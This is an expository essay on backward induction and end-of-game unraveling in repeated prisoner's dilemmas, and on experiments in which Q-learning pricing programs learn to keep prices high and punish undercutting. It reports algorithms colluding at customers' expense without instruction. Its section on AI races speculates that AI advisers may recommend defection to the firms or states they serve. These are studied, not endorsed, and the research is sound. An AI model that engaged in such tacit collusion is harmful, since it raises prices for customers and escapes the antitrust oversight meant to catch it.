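# Algorithmic collusion as a counterexample to end-of-game unraveling

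## Backward induction and what would refute it

In game theory, unraveling is the collapse of cooperation from the last round of a repeated game back to the first. Two players who deal with each other many times can sustain cooperation, because a player who cheats in one round can expect to be punished in a later one. Cheating in the last round can't be punished this way, so if both players know which round is last, both have reason to cheat in it. Foreseeing that, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Backward induction is this method of reasoning from the final move to the first.

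Some people fear that fast progress in artificial intelligence will give rival developers and states such a last round. Pricing software looks like evidence against the backward-induction argument, because programs that learn by trial and error, without reasoning back from any end, can settle into keeping prices high together. People use "unraveling" for at least three different claims, and whether these programs are a counterexample depends on which claim they mean.

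### The game and its payoffs

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used these payoffs to test how language models behave in such games:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
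|---|---|---|
| **A player cooperates** | 2 each | 0 for the player, 3 for the other |
| **A player defects** | 3 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0).

Many situations described as prisoner's dilemmas happen more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the arms budgets of military rivals and the prices of two competing firms as examples, and recommends a repeated game as the better model for both. In a repeated game, players can punish or reward each other for earlier moves, so it matters when they will stop meeting.

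### Working back from the tenth round

Suppose two players play this game for ten rounds, and both know the number of rounds in advance. Each collects 20 points if they cooperate throughout and 10 if they defect throughout.

No round follows round ten, so no reward or punishment can depend on what the players do in it. They therefore play it as a single game, and both defect whatever happened in the first nine rounds. In round nine, both players know that round ten will bring them 1 point each no matter what they do now, so they treat round nine as a single game too and defect. The same reasoning applies to round eight and each earlier round, back to round one. Both players end with 10 points, although they could have had 20 each.

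A player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects alone in the tenth earns 21 points instead of 20. If both players plan to do that, each gets 19, and a player who starts defecting in round nine instead gets 20. If both plan to defect from round nine, each gets 18, and a player who starts in round eight instead gets 19. Defecting one round before the other player always gains a point, so the same reasoning continues back to the first round. A game of a thousand rounds unravels the same way, in a thousand steps.

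A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which each plan is a best reply to the other. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the plans must also be best replies from every point the game could reach, including points they would never lead to. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to always defect. Many other pairs of plans are Nash equilibria. For example, a player might plan to defect throughout but to cooperate in round eight if he had slipped and cooperated in round seven. Since he never slips, that provision never affects play. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game still leads to defection in every round. If either player did cooperate, there would be a last round in which that happened. Only mutual defection would follow it, worth 1 point a round,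 and a player who keeps defecting can never get less than that. A player who cooperated in that last round could therefore have gained a point at once by defecting, and lost nothing later.

### What the proof assumes

Backward induction requires the players to have common knowledge of the last round, meaning that each knows when it comes, each knows that the other knows, and so on without limit. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that a commonly known upper bound is enough, even if the players don't know the exact date, because players who somehow reached the bound would defect there, and the induction could start from that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who can make at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so the shopkeeper and a customer can be certain that they will do business fewer than a trillion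 times. Nobody expects a shopkeeper to start cheating because of that calculation, which suggests that the induction depends heavily on common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a proof that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the single game has only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, so the players have nothing to promise or threaten for the final round. Suppose that after round ten the same two people also had to agree on a standard, with 3 points each if they settled on the good one and nothing if they settled on the bad one, and that either choice was stable once both expected it. Each could then say in advance that they would choose the good standard if the other cooperated in round ten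 and the bad one if the other defected. Cooperation holds because defecting would gain 1 point but lose 3. Benoît and Krishna (1998) build a general theory on this observation in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, in which the length of the game matters less than what players can still lose at the end. They treat any repeated game as a finite stretch followed by an "end-game", and prove that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium of a long game if the end-game has several equilibria and lets the players threaten one another severely enough.

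The players must also have common knowledge that both are rational. The best-known defense of this step is Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Aumann's theorem as stated does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because its players choose simultaneously. Ken Binmore had questioned the principle itself in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily stick to backward induction once somebody had departed from it. Suppose the players in the ten-round game have cooperated in the first four rounds. Backward induction requires each of them, in round five, to still believe that the other is a rational player who will now defect, although the other has just done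 the opposite four times. And if cooperating early would persuade the other player that one is not a strict maximizer, a strict maximizer might have good reason to cooperate.

This objection is stronger against the informal story than against the Nash result, whose proof doesn't depend on what players would believe after an unexpected move. But the Nash result does assume that each player correctly anticipates the other's whole plan, which people meeting for the first time can seldom do.

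### When nobody knows the last round

The game may instead have no fixed length, continuing after each round with a constant probability *p* and otherwise stopping. Economists call *p* the continuation probability. It works like a discount factor, since it makes little mathematical difference whether a player values future payoffs less or doubts that the game will continue. If *p* is above zero, the number of rounds has no upper bound, so there is no last round to reason back from.

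The simplest cooperative plan for such a game is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good. Suppose that the other player follows it. Cooperating forever is worth

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*).

Defecting now brings 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

3 + *p* + *p*² + … = 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − *p*) ≥ 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying through by (1 − *p*) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*p*, and so

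*p* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting gains 1 point today and loses 1 point in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the players can expect at least one more round on average, which is true exactly when *p* is at least one half. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can do better by switching back alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same threshold for any prisoner's dilemma and point out that grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so if it cannot deter defection, no milder plan will.

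An open-ended game that lasts two rounds on average can support full cooperation, while a game of exactly a thousand rounds cannot, because its players know which round is last. But removing the last round doesn't guarantee that cooperation is possible. Benoît and Krishna construct a prisoner's dilemma with no last round in which the chance of continuing declines toward one half and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

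Players can cooperate when *p* clears the threshold, but they may not. Always defecting is still an equilibrium at any *p*, and a player who starts by cooperating risks earning 0 in the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss a stricter standard, under which cooperation must be the better choice even for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that standard requires *p* to be at least 2/3.

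### Three claims called unraveling

"Unraveling" can refer to the theorem that, under the assumptions above, players never cooperate in a game of known finite length. Only an error in the proof could refute this theorem; an experiment could not. When people in a laboratory cooperate in a ten-round game, some assumption does not hold for them. Perhaps they care about the other player's earnings or doubt the other player's reasoning. Such results tell us about people and limit where we can apply the theorem.

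A different claim is that cooperation falls when the horizon, the number of further rounds the players expect, gets shorter. This does not follow from the theorem, though it is often treated as if it did. Under the theorem, cooperation is zero whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand, so shortening the game changes nothing. The claim's theoretical support comes from the open-ended game, where a falling *p* eventually drops below the threshold. Behavior would refute the claim if cooperation did not fall when the horizon was shortened and the rest of the game stayed the same.

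People have so far behaved as the theory predicts on that test. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had students play prisoner's dilemmas for money. They cooperated 9 percent of the time in single games and 38 percent when the continuation probability was 3/4. He also ran games of fixed length, matched to the expected length of the open-ended ones. First-round cooperation was higher in the open-ended games, so the players were responding to the lack of a known end as well as to the number of rounds. He also compared two slightly different payoff tables at a continuation probability of 1/2, where only one table made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of cases under that table and in less than 3 percent under the other.

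Experience strengthens the effect considerably. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated first-round cooperation for payoffs somewhat more favorable to cooperation than 3, 2, 1 and 0. For people playing their first repeated game, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased the estimate only from 49 to 62 percent, so anyone who tested the claim on beginners alone might have concluded that the horizon hardly matters. By the fifteenth game, the same change increased it from 20 to 81 percent.

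In games with a known last round, people also cooperate more when the game is longer, which the theorem does not predict. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, attribute this to the value of cooperating. More rounds increase the potential gain from a cooperative partner, while the loss from trusting an uncooperative one stays the same. When they lengthened the game but adjusted the payoffs to keep that balance constant, first-round cooperation stayed about the same. In other settings, a change that shortens the horizon may also alter the stakes, which can matter as much.

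The third claim is a forecast that actual agents will stop cooperating when they face an end they can recognize. People make this claim when they say that a particular truce or cartel "will unravel". It is the boldest of the three because it concerns what real players do, with whatever knowledge and habits they have. The forecast must also specify when cooperation will stop. If it predicts defection from round one, ordinary people refute it every time they cooperate early in a ten-round game. If it predicts that cooperation will erode with practice, the evidence supports it better. Embrey and colleagues found that once players had learned to cooperate up to some point and then defect, that point moved earlier from game to game, though often slowly. Refuting this version would require agents who can see the end coming, have had time to learn what it implies, and still keep cooperating.

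Backward induction's prediction may hold for some kinds of agents but not others. A result for people, for programs that learn from their own play, or for programs that reason from a description of the game is weak evidence about the other two.

### Pricing software and AI races

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without making an agreement. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, date the concept to around 2015 and its prominence to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In the 2020 paper's experiments, simple learning programs came to charge high prices and punish price cuts. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates from experience.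 Wu and Zeevi note that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion uses a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma. Charging a high price counts as cooperation and undercutting as defection, so "cooperation" here is between the sellers, at the customers' expense. High prices alone do not establish collusion. Calvano and colleagues explain that economists reserve the word for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, because programs may also charge too much when they have failed to learn what would earn them more. They cite earlier simulations in which programs with no memory, and so no way to punish anyone, restricted their output even more than programs that could punish.

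The question arises for AI because of a worry about races, in which firms or states compete to reach more capable systems first and caution slows a competitor down. Cooperating would mean pacing, or deliberately holding development to a speed that safety work can match, and defecting would mean pulling ahead. Fast progress might shorten the horizon by making it doubtful that today's rivals will still be dealing with each other on similar terms in a few years, which would act like a fall in *p*. It might also make an end visible, such as a point after which the leader need no longer fear retaliation, and this would give backward induction a place to start. Both are conjectures. Each side may also ask an AI system what to do, and a system that reasons well from a description of the game may recommend defection to its principal, the firm or state it serves, while the other side's system does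 the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such delegation, because companies that insist on close human oversight would be at a disadvantage against companies that hand decisions over. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models consistently defect when the game has only one round.

One position is that learning programs refute unraveling, at least as a claim about what capable agents will do, because they can cooperate without reasoning about the end of the game. Opponents reply that the pricing experiments never tested unraveling, because the programs in the standard experiment play an infinitely repeated game and have no last round to reason back from. Others leave the pricing programs aside and argue that reasoning players can also cooperate before a known end, if they have some doubt about each other or if one adopts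 a different standard of rational play. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes such a standard, which allows full cooperation, including in the last round, in any game of three or more rounds when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

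## The case that colluding algorithms refute unraveling

Cooperation between sellers is usually explained by agreement, as when members of a cartel meet and settle on a price, or by foresight, as when each seller works out that undercutting the others today would start a price war tomorrow. But when sellers know which round is the last, foresight undermines cooperation, because backward induction leads them to undercut from the start. The strongest case against unraveling rests on pricing programs that rely on neither agreement nor foresight. They exchange no messages and start with no knowledge of the market, yet they learn to make undercutting unprofitable.

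### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action it could take. Each cell holds the program's current estimate of the long-run value of taking that action in that state, with later payoffs discounted.

In each period the program takes an action, receives a payoff and arrives in a new state. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

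new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the old state, *a* the action, *π* the payoff and *s*′ the new state. The last term is the highest number in the row for the new state. The learning rate *α* sets how much weight the new information gets, and *δ* is the discount factor, which serves the same function as the continuation probability *p* in the open-ended game.

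Suppose such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with *α* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.95. Both players cooperated in the last round, and the cell for defecting in that state holds 30. The program defects, the other player cooperates, and the program receives 3. In the row for the new state, where the program has just defected, the highest number is only 25, because play from there has led to low payoffs before. The revised estimate is 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.95 × 25), or about 29.5. The estimate for defecting fell even though defecting had just earned the highest payoff in the game. Past punishment lowers the numbers in the table, and the program never works out what the other player will do or why.

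The program also has to experiment, because if it always took the action with the highest number, it would never find out what the others were worth. In period *t* it picks an action at random with probability *ε* = e^(−*βt*), and otherwise takes the action with the highest number. If *β* is 0.000004, it chooses at random all of the time at the start, 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

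Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy for a single program in a fixed environment, under certain conditions. When two programs learn at once, each keeps changing the other's environment, and the proof no longer applies. No general result guarantees that they will converge on stable policies, so economists have mostly had to run the programs to find out what they do.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

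Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market. Each sold its own variety of a product at the same unit cost. Customers chose one of the two varieties or bought neither, according to logit demand, a standard formula in which a lower price gradually attracts more buyers. The programs set their prices at the same time, choosing from 15 evenly spaced values that ran from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program's memory covered one period, so the state consisted of the two prices just charged, which gave 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95.

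Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended when neither program's preferred action had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, and nearly all sessions reached that point. This took 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the range of settings. Profit gain is 0 percent at the competitive profit and 100 percent at the profit of a shared monopoly. The economists tried 10,000 combinations of *α* and *β*, and the average profit gain was always between 70 and 90 percent. It was 85 percent at the setting they studied most closely, with *α* at 0.15 and *β* at 0.000004.

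High prices might just mean the programs had learned badly. To check, the team calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions the two strategies formed a Nash equilibrium, and profits in those sessions were as high as in the rest. Programs that fell short of the best reply usually lost very little, and the average loss across all sessions was 0.2 percent. The programs rarely met the stricter standard of subgame perfection, which also requires best replies in states they had stopped visiting.

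The team also removed the programs' memory, so neither could respond to a price cut. Profits were then only slightly above the level that the coarse price grid alone would produce. If the programs had simply been slow to discover undercutting, they should have kept prices high without memory too.

### Forcing one seller to undercut

The best-known part of the study tests what happens after cheating. Once a pair of programs had settled on their strategies, the researchers forced one of them to charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next period.

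A price war followed. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent in the next period, regardless of the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the seller that had been forced to undercut earned less than if it had never done so, typically by 3 or 4 percent of its discounted profits.

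After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the level of that cut in the next period. Punishment would produce this further drop, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not. Across the settings the researchers tried, harsher punishment went with higher profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) casts doubt on the test, citing evidence that strategies that are neither equilibria nor schemes of reward and punishment can produce the same pattern.

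Grim trigger, the strategy theorists use most, never appeared. Calvano and colleagues attribute its absence to the random choices each program makes while it learns. Sooner or later one program undercuts the other by accident, and two programs following grim trigger would then be stuck in a price war until further random choices got them out. The strategies that survived could restart cooperation. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from each of the 225 possible states.

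### Harder markets

Economists expect collusion to be more difficult with more sellers, unequal costs or unpredictable demand. Each of these reduced the profit gain, but none brought it close to zero:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers with equal costs | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's cost | 71% |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 70% |
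| One seller entering and leaving at random | below 60% |

Part of the drop with more sellers comes from the size of the table, which grows to more than 750,000 cells with four sellers. When the team gave three sellers more time to experiment, the profit gain rose to about 75 percent. Early laboratory studies with people often found collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later studies found more. Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Fewer than 10 percent of the sessions with entry and exit ended in a Nash equilibrium, and undercutting was profitable in a fair number of cases.

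The researchers also split up trained pairs and matched the programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So the programs had learned to coordinate with a particular partner rather than to charge high prices in general, and they had to learn again with a new one.

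The programs did all this without an agreement, leaving "no trace whatever of concerted action," in the words of Calvano and colleagues. This is awkward for the law because, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, American regulators have relied for more than a century on banning secret deals between sellers.

One fair objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. At one price change an hour, 850,000 periods is almost a century. But Q-learning is slow partly because it revises one cell at a time, and faster methods exist. The neural networks in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also adjust their estimates for nearby prices, and could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. They did so less reliably, since learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in only 36 percent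 of simulations. As evidence from a real market, Frick cites Assad and colleagues' finding that German petrol stations' margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone.

### Taking turns, and starting from defection

The result also holds when sellers take turns setting prices. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) had two Q-learning programs do this. They sold an identical product, so all customers went to the cheaper seller. Each program's only input was its rival's current price, and it had no record of its own. With seven possible prices and a discount factor of 0.95, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive Nash equilibrium, and 241 of those reached the monopoly price, which maximizes joint profit. Klein then repeated the forced undercutting in those 241 runs. The outcome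 was similar: a price war, a net loss for the cheater and a return to the monopoly price.

With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other step by step until one of them, always the same one in a given run, jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark. This result is weaker support for the case, because high prices persisted without the mutual best replies that make cooperation stable.

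Simulations show that learners can cooperate, but they leave it unclear how two programs that are both defecting could start. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that such programs can learn to cooperate and show how. In their model, a program plays against a copy of itself, and the two share a table of value estimates and remember only the previous round. They begin by always defecting, but the table's initial values for cooperation are higher than mutual defection can deliver. As they keep defecting, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls below the estimate for cooperating. Both then cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate for a while. Meanwhile, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls, and once it is low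 enough, they cooperate in every round.

They arrive at a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Cheating once therefore leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. This deters cheating only if the discounted loss from that round exceeds the gain from cheating. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cheating gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in the next round, so the discounted loss is always too small. If mutual cooperation earned 2.5 points, cheating would gain 0.5 and lose 1.5, and any discount factor above one third would be enough to deter it. The proof therefore covers only games in which the payoff from mutual cooperation is fairly high, and it needs the optimistic starting values. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the effect of such values in their pricing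 game. When they filled the table with large numbers and switched off the random experiments, the programs learned to collude almost perfectly.

### Programs and people in the same games

Whether a profit gain of 85 percent is impressive depends on what people would achieve. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared programs with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They used games that other economists had run in laboratories and added 240 participants to fill the gaps. Mutual defection gave each player 25, while a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation gave each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the game. Combining these three payoffs with four discount factors made twelve games. The programs used the same learning settings as the main pricing experiment, and the researchers measured cooperation after learning had finished,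 over 1,000 runs of each game.

| Discount factor | Cooperation pays 32: programs / people | Cooperation pays 40: programs / people | Cooperation pays 48: programs / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest when cooperation paid 40 and the discount factor was 0.75. People cooperated 60 percent of the time in that game, and the programs hardly at all. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation there from a discount factor of 0.40, and even the stricter standard that Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, which allows for a partner who may always defect, requires about 0.61. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that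 people cooperate more because they have a lifetime of practice and can read each other's intentions, while a program starts with no prior knowledge.

When the researchers made the programs experiment more, raising the expected number of random visits to each cell from 20 to 1,000, the programs' cooperation rate overtook people's by 2 to 4 percentage points, but only when the discount factor was 0.95 and the payoff for cooperating was at least 40. In several less favorable games, the extra experimenting made programs cooperate less. For example, when the payoff for cooperating was 40 and the discount factor was 0.90, their cooperation rate fell from 39 to about 20 percent.

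The programs also cooperated using different strategies from people, who mostly used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Many programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and many others learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, which is the alternating stage in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two programs that stay at that stage cooperate every second round. Cooperating only after mutual defection was the most common strategy when cooperation paid 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.90, and it explains why the programs' cooperation dipped between 0.90 and 0.95. This strategy is also easy to exploit, so some of the cooperation in the table is less protected against exploitation than the pricing results suggest.

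Learning to cooperate was even harder when partners changed. When the researchers rematched programs at random within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10 percent except when the discount factor was 0.95 and the payoff was at least 40.

### What the learners refute

These experiments show that agents that never compute an equilibrium can reach cooperation and defend it, using only a table of past results. An agent may therefore cooperate even if it cannot do backward induction or any other strategic reasoning.

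This counts against the prediction that real agents will stop cooperating once they know when the game will end, though it doesn't refute the theorem. The programs of Calvano and colleagues form no expectations about a last round from which to reason backward. Their state contains two prices and no date, so a trained program would treat a final period like any other and would have no reason to cut prices as it approached. If agents like these made the decisions, cooperation might survive a known end. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments had a last period and a program that could observe the date might learn to behave differently.

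The same experiments support unraveling's claim that cooperation falls as the horizon gets shorter. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor step by step, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. Most of that 16 percent may come from the price grid, which can produce a gain of about 12 percent even when sellers price competitively. The decline began well before the discount factor reached 0.40, the point below which grim trigger can no longer sustain the monopoly price. Below 0.35 the profit gain rose slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning. Klein found the same general pattern, with programs settling on the competitive outcome when the discount factor was low.

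The people in the comparison by Kasberger and colleagues played games that ended at random, while the programs' main training never ended and used a discount factor that made future payoffs count for less. These setups are not quite equivalent, but the researchers also trained pairs of programs on games that ended at random, with the same two starting again each time, and cooperation rates were similar.

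The programs may be more sensitive to a shorter horizon than people are. When the payoff from cooperation was 40, lowering the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.75 reduced people's cooperation from 80 to 60 percent. The programs' cooperation fell from 39 percent to almost zero, although mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium.

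## The case that pricing experiments do not test unraveling

A critic can accept the results of these experiments and still deny that they count against unraveling. The sellers never face a last period, so game theory already allows them to collude. The high prices also may not be cooperation, because a program can end up charging them simply by failing to discover that undercutting is profitable.

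### No last period

Calvano and colleagues had their programs play an infinitely repeated game. Each simulation eventually stopped, but the programs couldn't predict this and valued future profits as if the market would never close, so backward induction had no known final round to start from.

The discount factor also left plenty of room for collusion. Read as a continuation probability, 0.95 means that the sellers can expect 19 more periods after the present one. How many they need depends on the payoffs, which are easiest to see in a simplified version of the same market that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed. Sellers there choose only between the competitive price, about 1.47, and the monopoly price, about 1.93, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

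| | The other charges the monopoly price | The other charges the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| **A seller charges the monopoly price** | 0.338 each | 0.118 for the seller, 0.368 for the other |
| **A seller charges the competitive price** | 0.368 for the seller, 0.118 for the other | 0.223 each |

Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price here if the discount factor is at least

(0.368 − 0.338)/(0.368 − 0.223) ≈ 0.21.

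The stricter standard, which allows for a partner who may always defect, requires about 0.54. When all 15 prices are available, a seller can choose a more profitable price cut, which raises the grim trigger threshold to about 0.40. All these thresholds are far below 0.95.

The benchmark makes the results look more surprising than they are. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that researchers in this field measure collusion against the equilibrium of a single game, although patient players can sustain a wide range of better outcomes in a repeated one. Programs with a profit gain of 85 percent earned much more than sellers who meet once would, but that can still be within what theory allows for sellers who meet indefinitely.

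The pricing experiments do not test the prediction that real agents will stop cooperating when they recognize an end, because the experiments had no last period. Programs that don't track the date would probably keep cooperating through a last period, but people who didn't know which round was last might do the same, and nobody would take that as evidence against backward induction. Testing the prediction requires learning programs that can recognize the last period, and economists have run such experiments.

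### Too little experimenting

Learning programs can also reach high prices without rewards and punishments, most simply by stopping their experiments too soon. Suppose a Q-learning program tries undercutting a few times when its rival's price also happens to be low. It will underestimate the profit from undercutting, and if it then stops experimenting, it never tries again and so never corrects the error. Both sellers may stay at a high price that either could profitably undercut.

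Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found something like this among algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, using battery operation as their example. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin show that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication.

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) responded by testing when learners collude and when they merely fail to learn. Two programs sold an identical product, which cost 1 to make, to customers who would pay up to 2. In some runs the programs experimented at random, as in the 2020 study. In others they started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and switched prices as each one fell short of its estimate. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish each other, the random experimenters almost always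 settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. The programs with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared when the programs remembered one period but gave almost no weight to future profits.

Programs that experimented at random and had both memory and patience earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts. Programs with inflated estimates that lacked memory or patience kept prices high without punishing price cuts. This is good evidence that the collusion in the 2020 study was not just due to too little experimenting. It also confirms the critics' point that one can't tell from the price alone whether programs are colluding.

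### Learning in step

Programs can also coordinate even when each experiments independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learning programs in a prisoner's dilemma about a shared investment. Each player has 2 dollars and may put them into a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. With *g* at 1.8, each gets 3.60 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. The programs have no memory, so each keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

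The two programs still cooperate much of the time, in cycles. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random, earns 3.80 and raises its estimate for defecting. When that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the program switches to defection, and the other soon follows because it earns little by cooperating alone. Both now earn 2 a round. Their estimates for defecting drop fast because they revise them almost every round, while their estimates for cooperating hardly change and still reflect the rounds in which both cooperated. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

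More experimenting breaks the cycle. In a continuous approximation of the learning process, with both programs starting from the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the programs always end up defecting if they choose at random with a probability of at least

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

The threshold is two thirds when *g* is 1.8 and defecting alone gains 0.20, but only 18 percent when *g* is 1.2 and the gain is 0.80. So this kind of cooperation is most fragile when the temptation to defect is large. Programs that revise both estimates equally fast never enter the cycle.

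Defenders of the 2020 study can reply that coupling needs no memory. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, most of the extra profit disappeared, so coupling can't account for much of it.

### Coincidence that looks like a cartel

*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two sellers who care only about current profit, so fear of later punishment cannot restrain them. Each seller's algorithm assigns weights to two hypotheses, one that the rival's price is constant and the other that it moves with the seller's own. Small independent shocks disturb both prices, which mostly stay near the competitive level. Occasionally the shocks happen to coincide for a while, and both algorithms give more weight to the second hypothesis.

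That hypothesis has a large effect on the price. Suppose that costs are zero and that each seller's sales are 10, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If each takes the other's price as given, both end up charging 3.33. A seller who expects its rival to match its price expects sales of 10 minus that price, so its best price is 5, which is also what a cartel would charge. As both sellers raise prices together, the data seem to support the hypothesis that each follows the other. Near the cartel price, prices stop rising, the correlation between them fades, and the sellers undercut each other until prices return to the competitive level.

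On a chart this looks like a cartel followed by a price war, although neither seller is punishing the other. Cho and Williams conclude that a coordinated price increase is evidence of collusion only if one also knows how the algorithms work. Forcing a price cut provides some of that information. In the 2020 study, the experimenters chose when to cut the price and the rival responded with a strategy it had already learned, so coinciding shocks couldn't have caused the price war.

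### High prices without threats or mistakes

In the models so far, at least one seller's estimates are wrong. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that better algorithms don't always bring prices down. In its model, the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable policy against that algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level even if the second seller can choose only a fixed mixture of prices, which never responds to anything and so can't be used as a threat.

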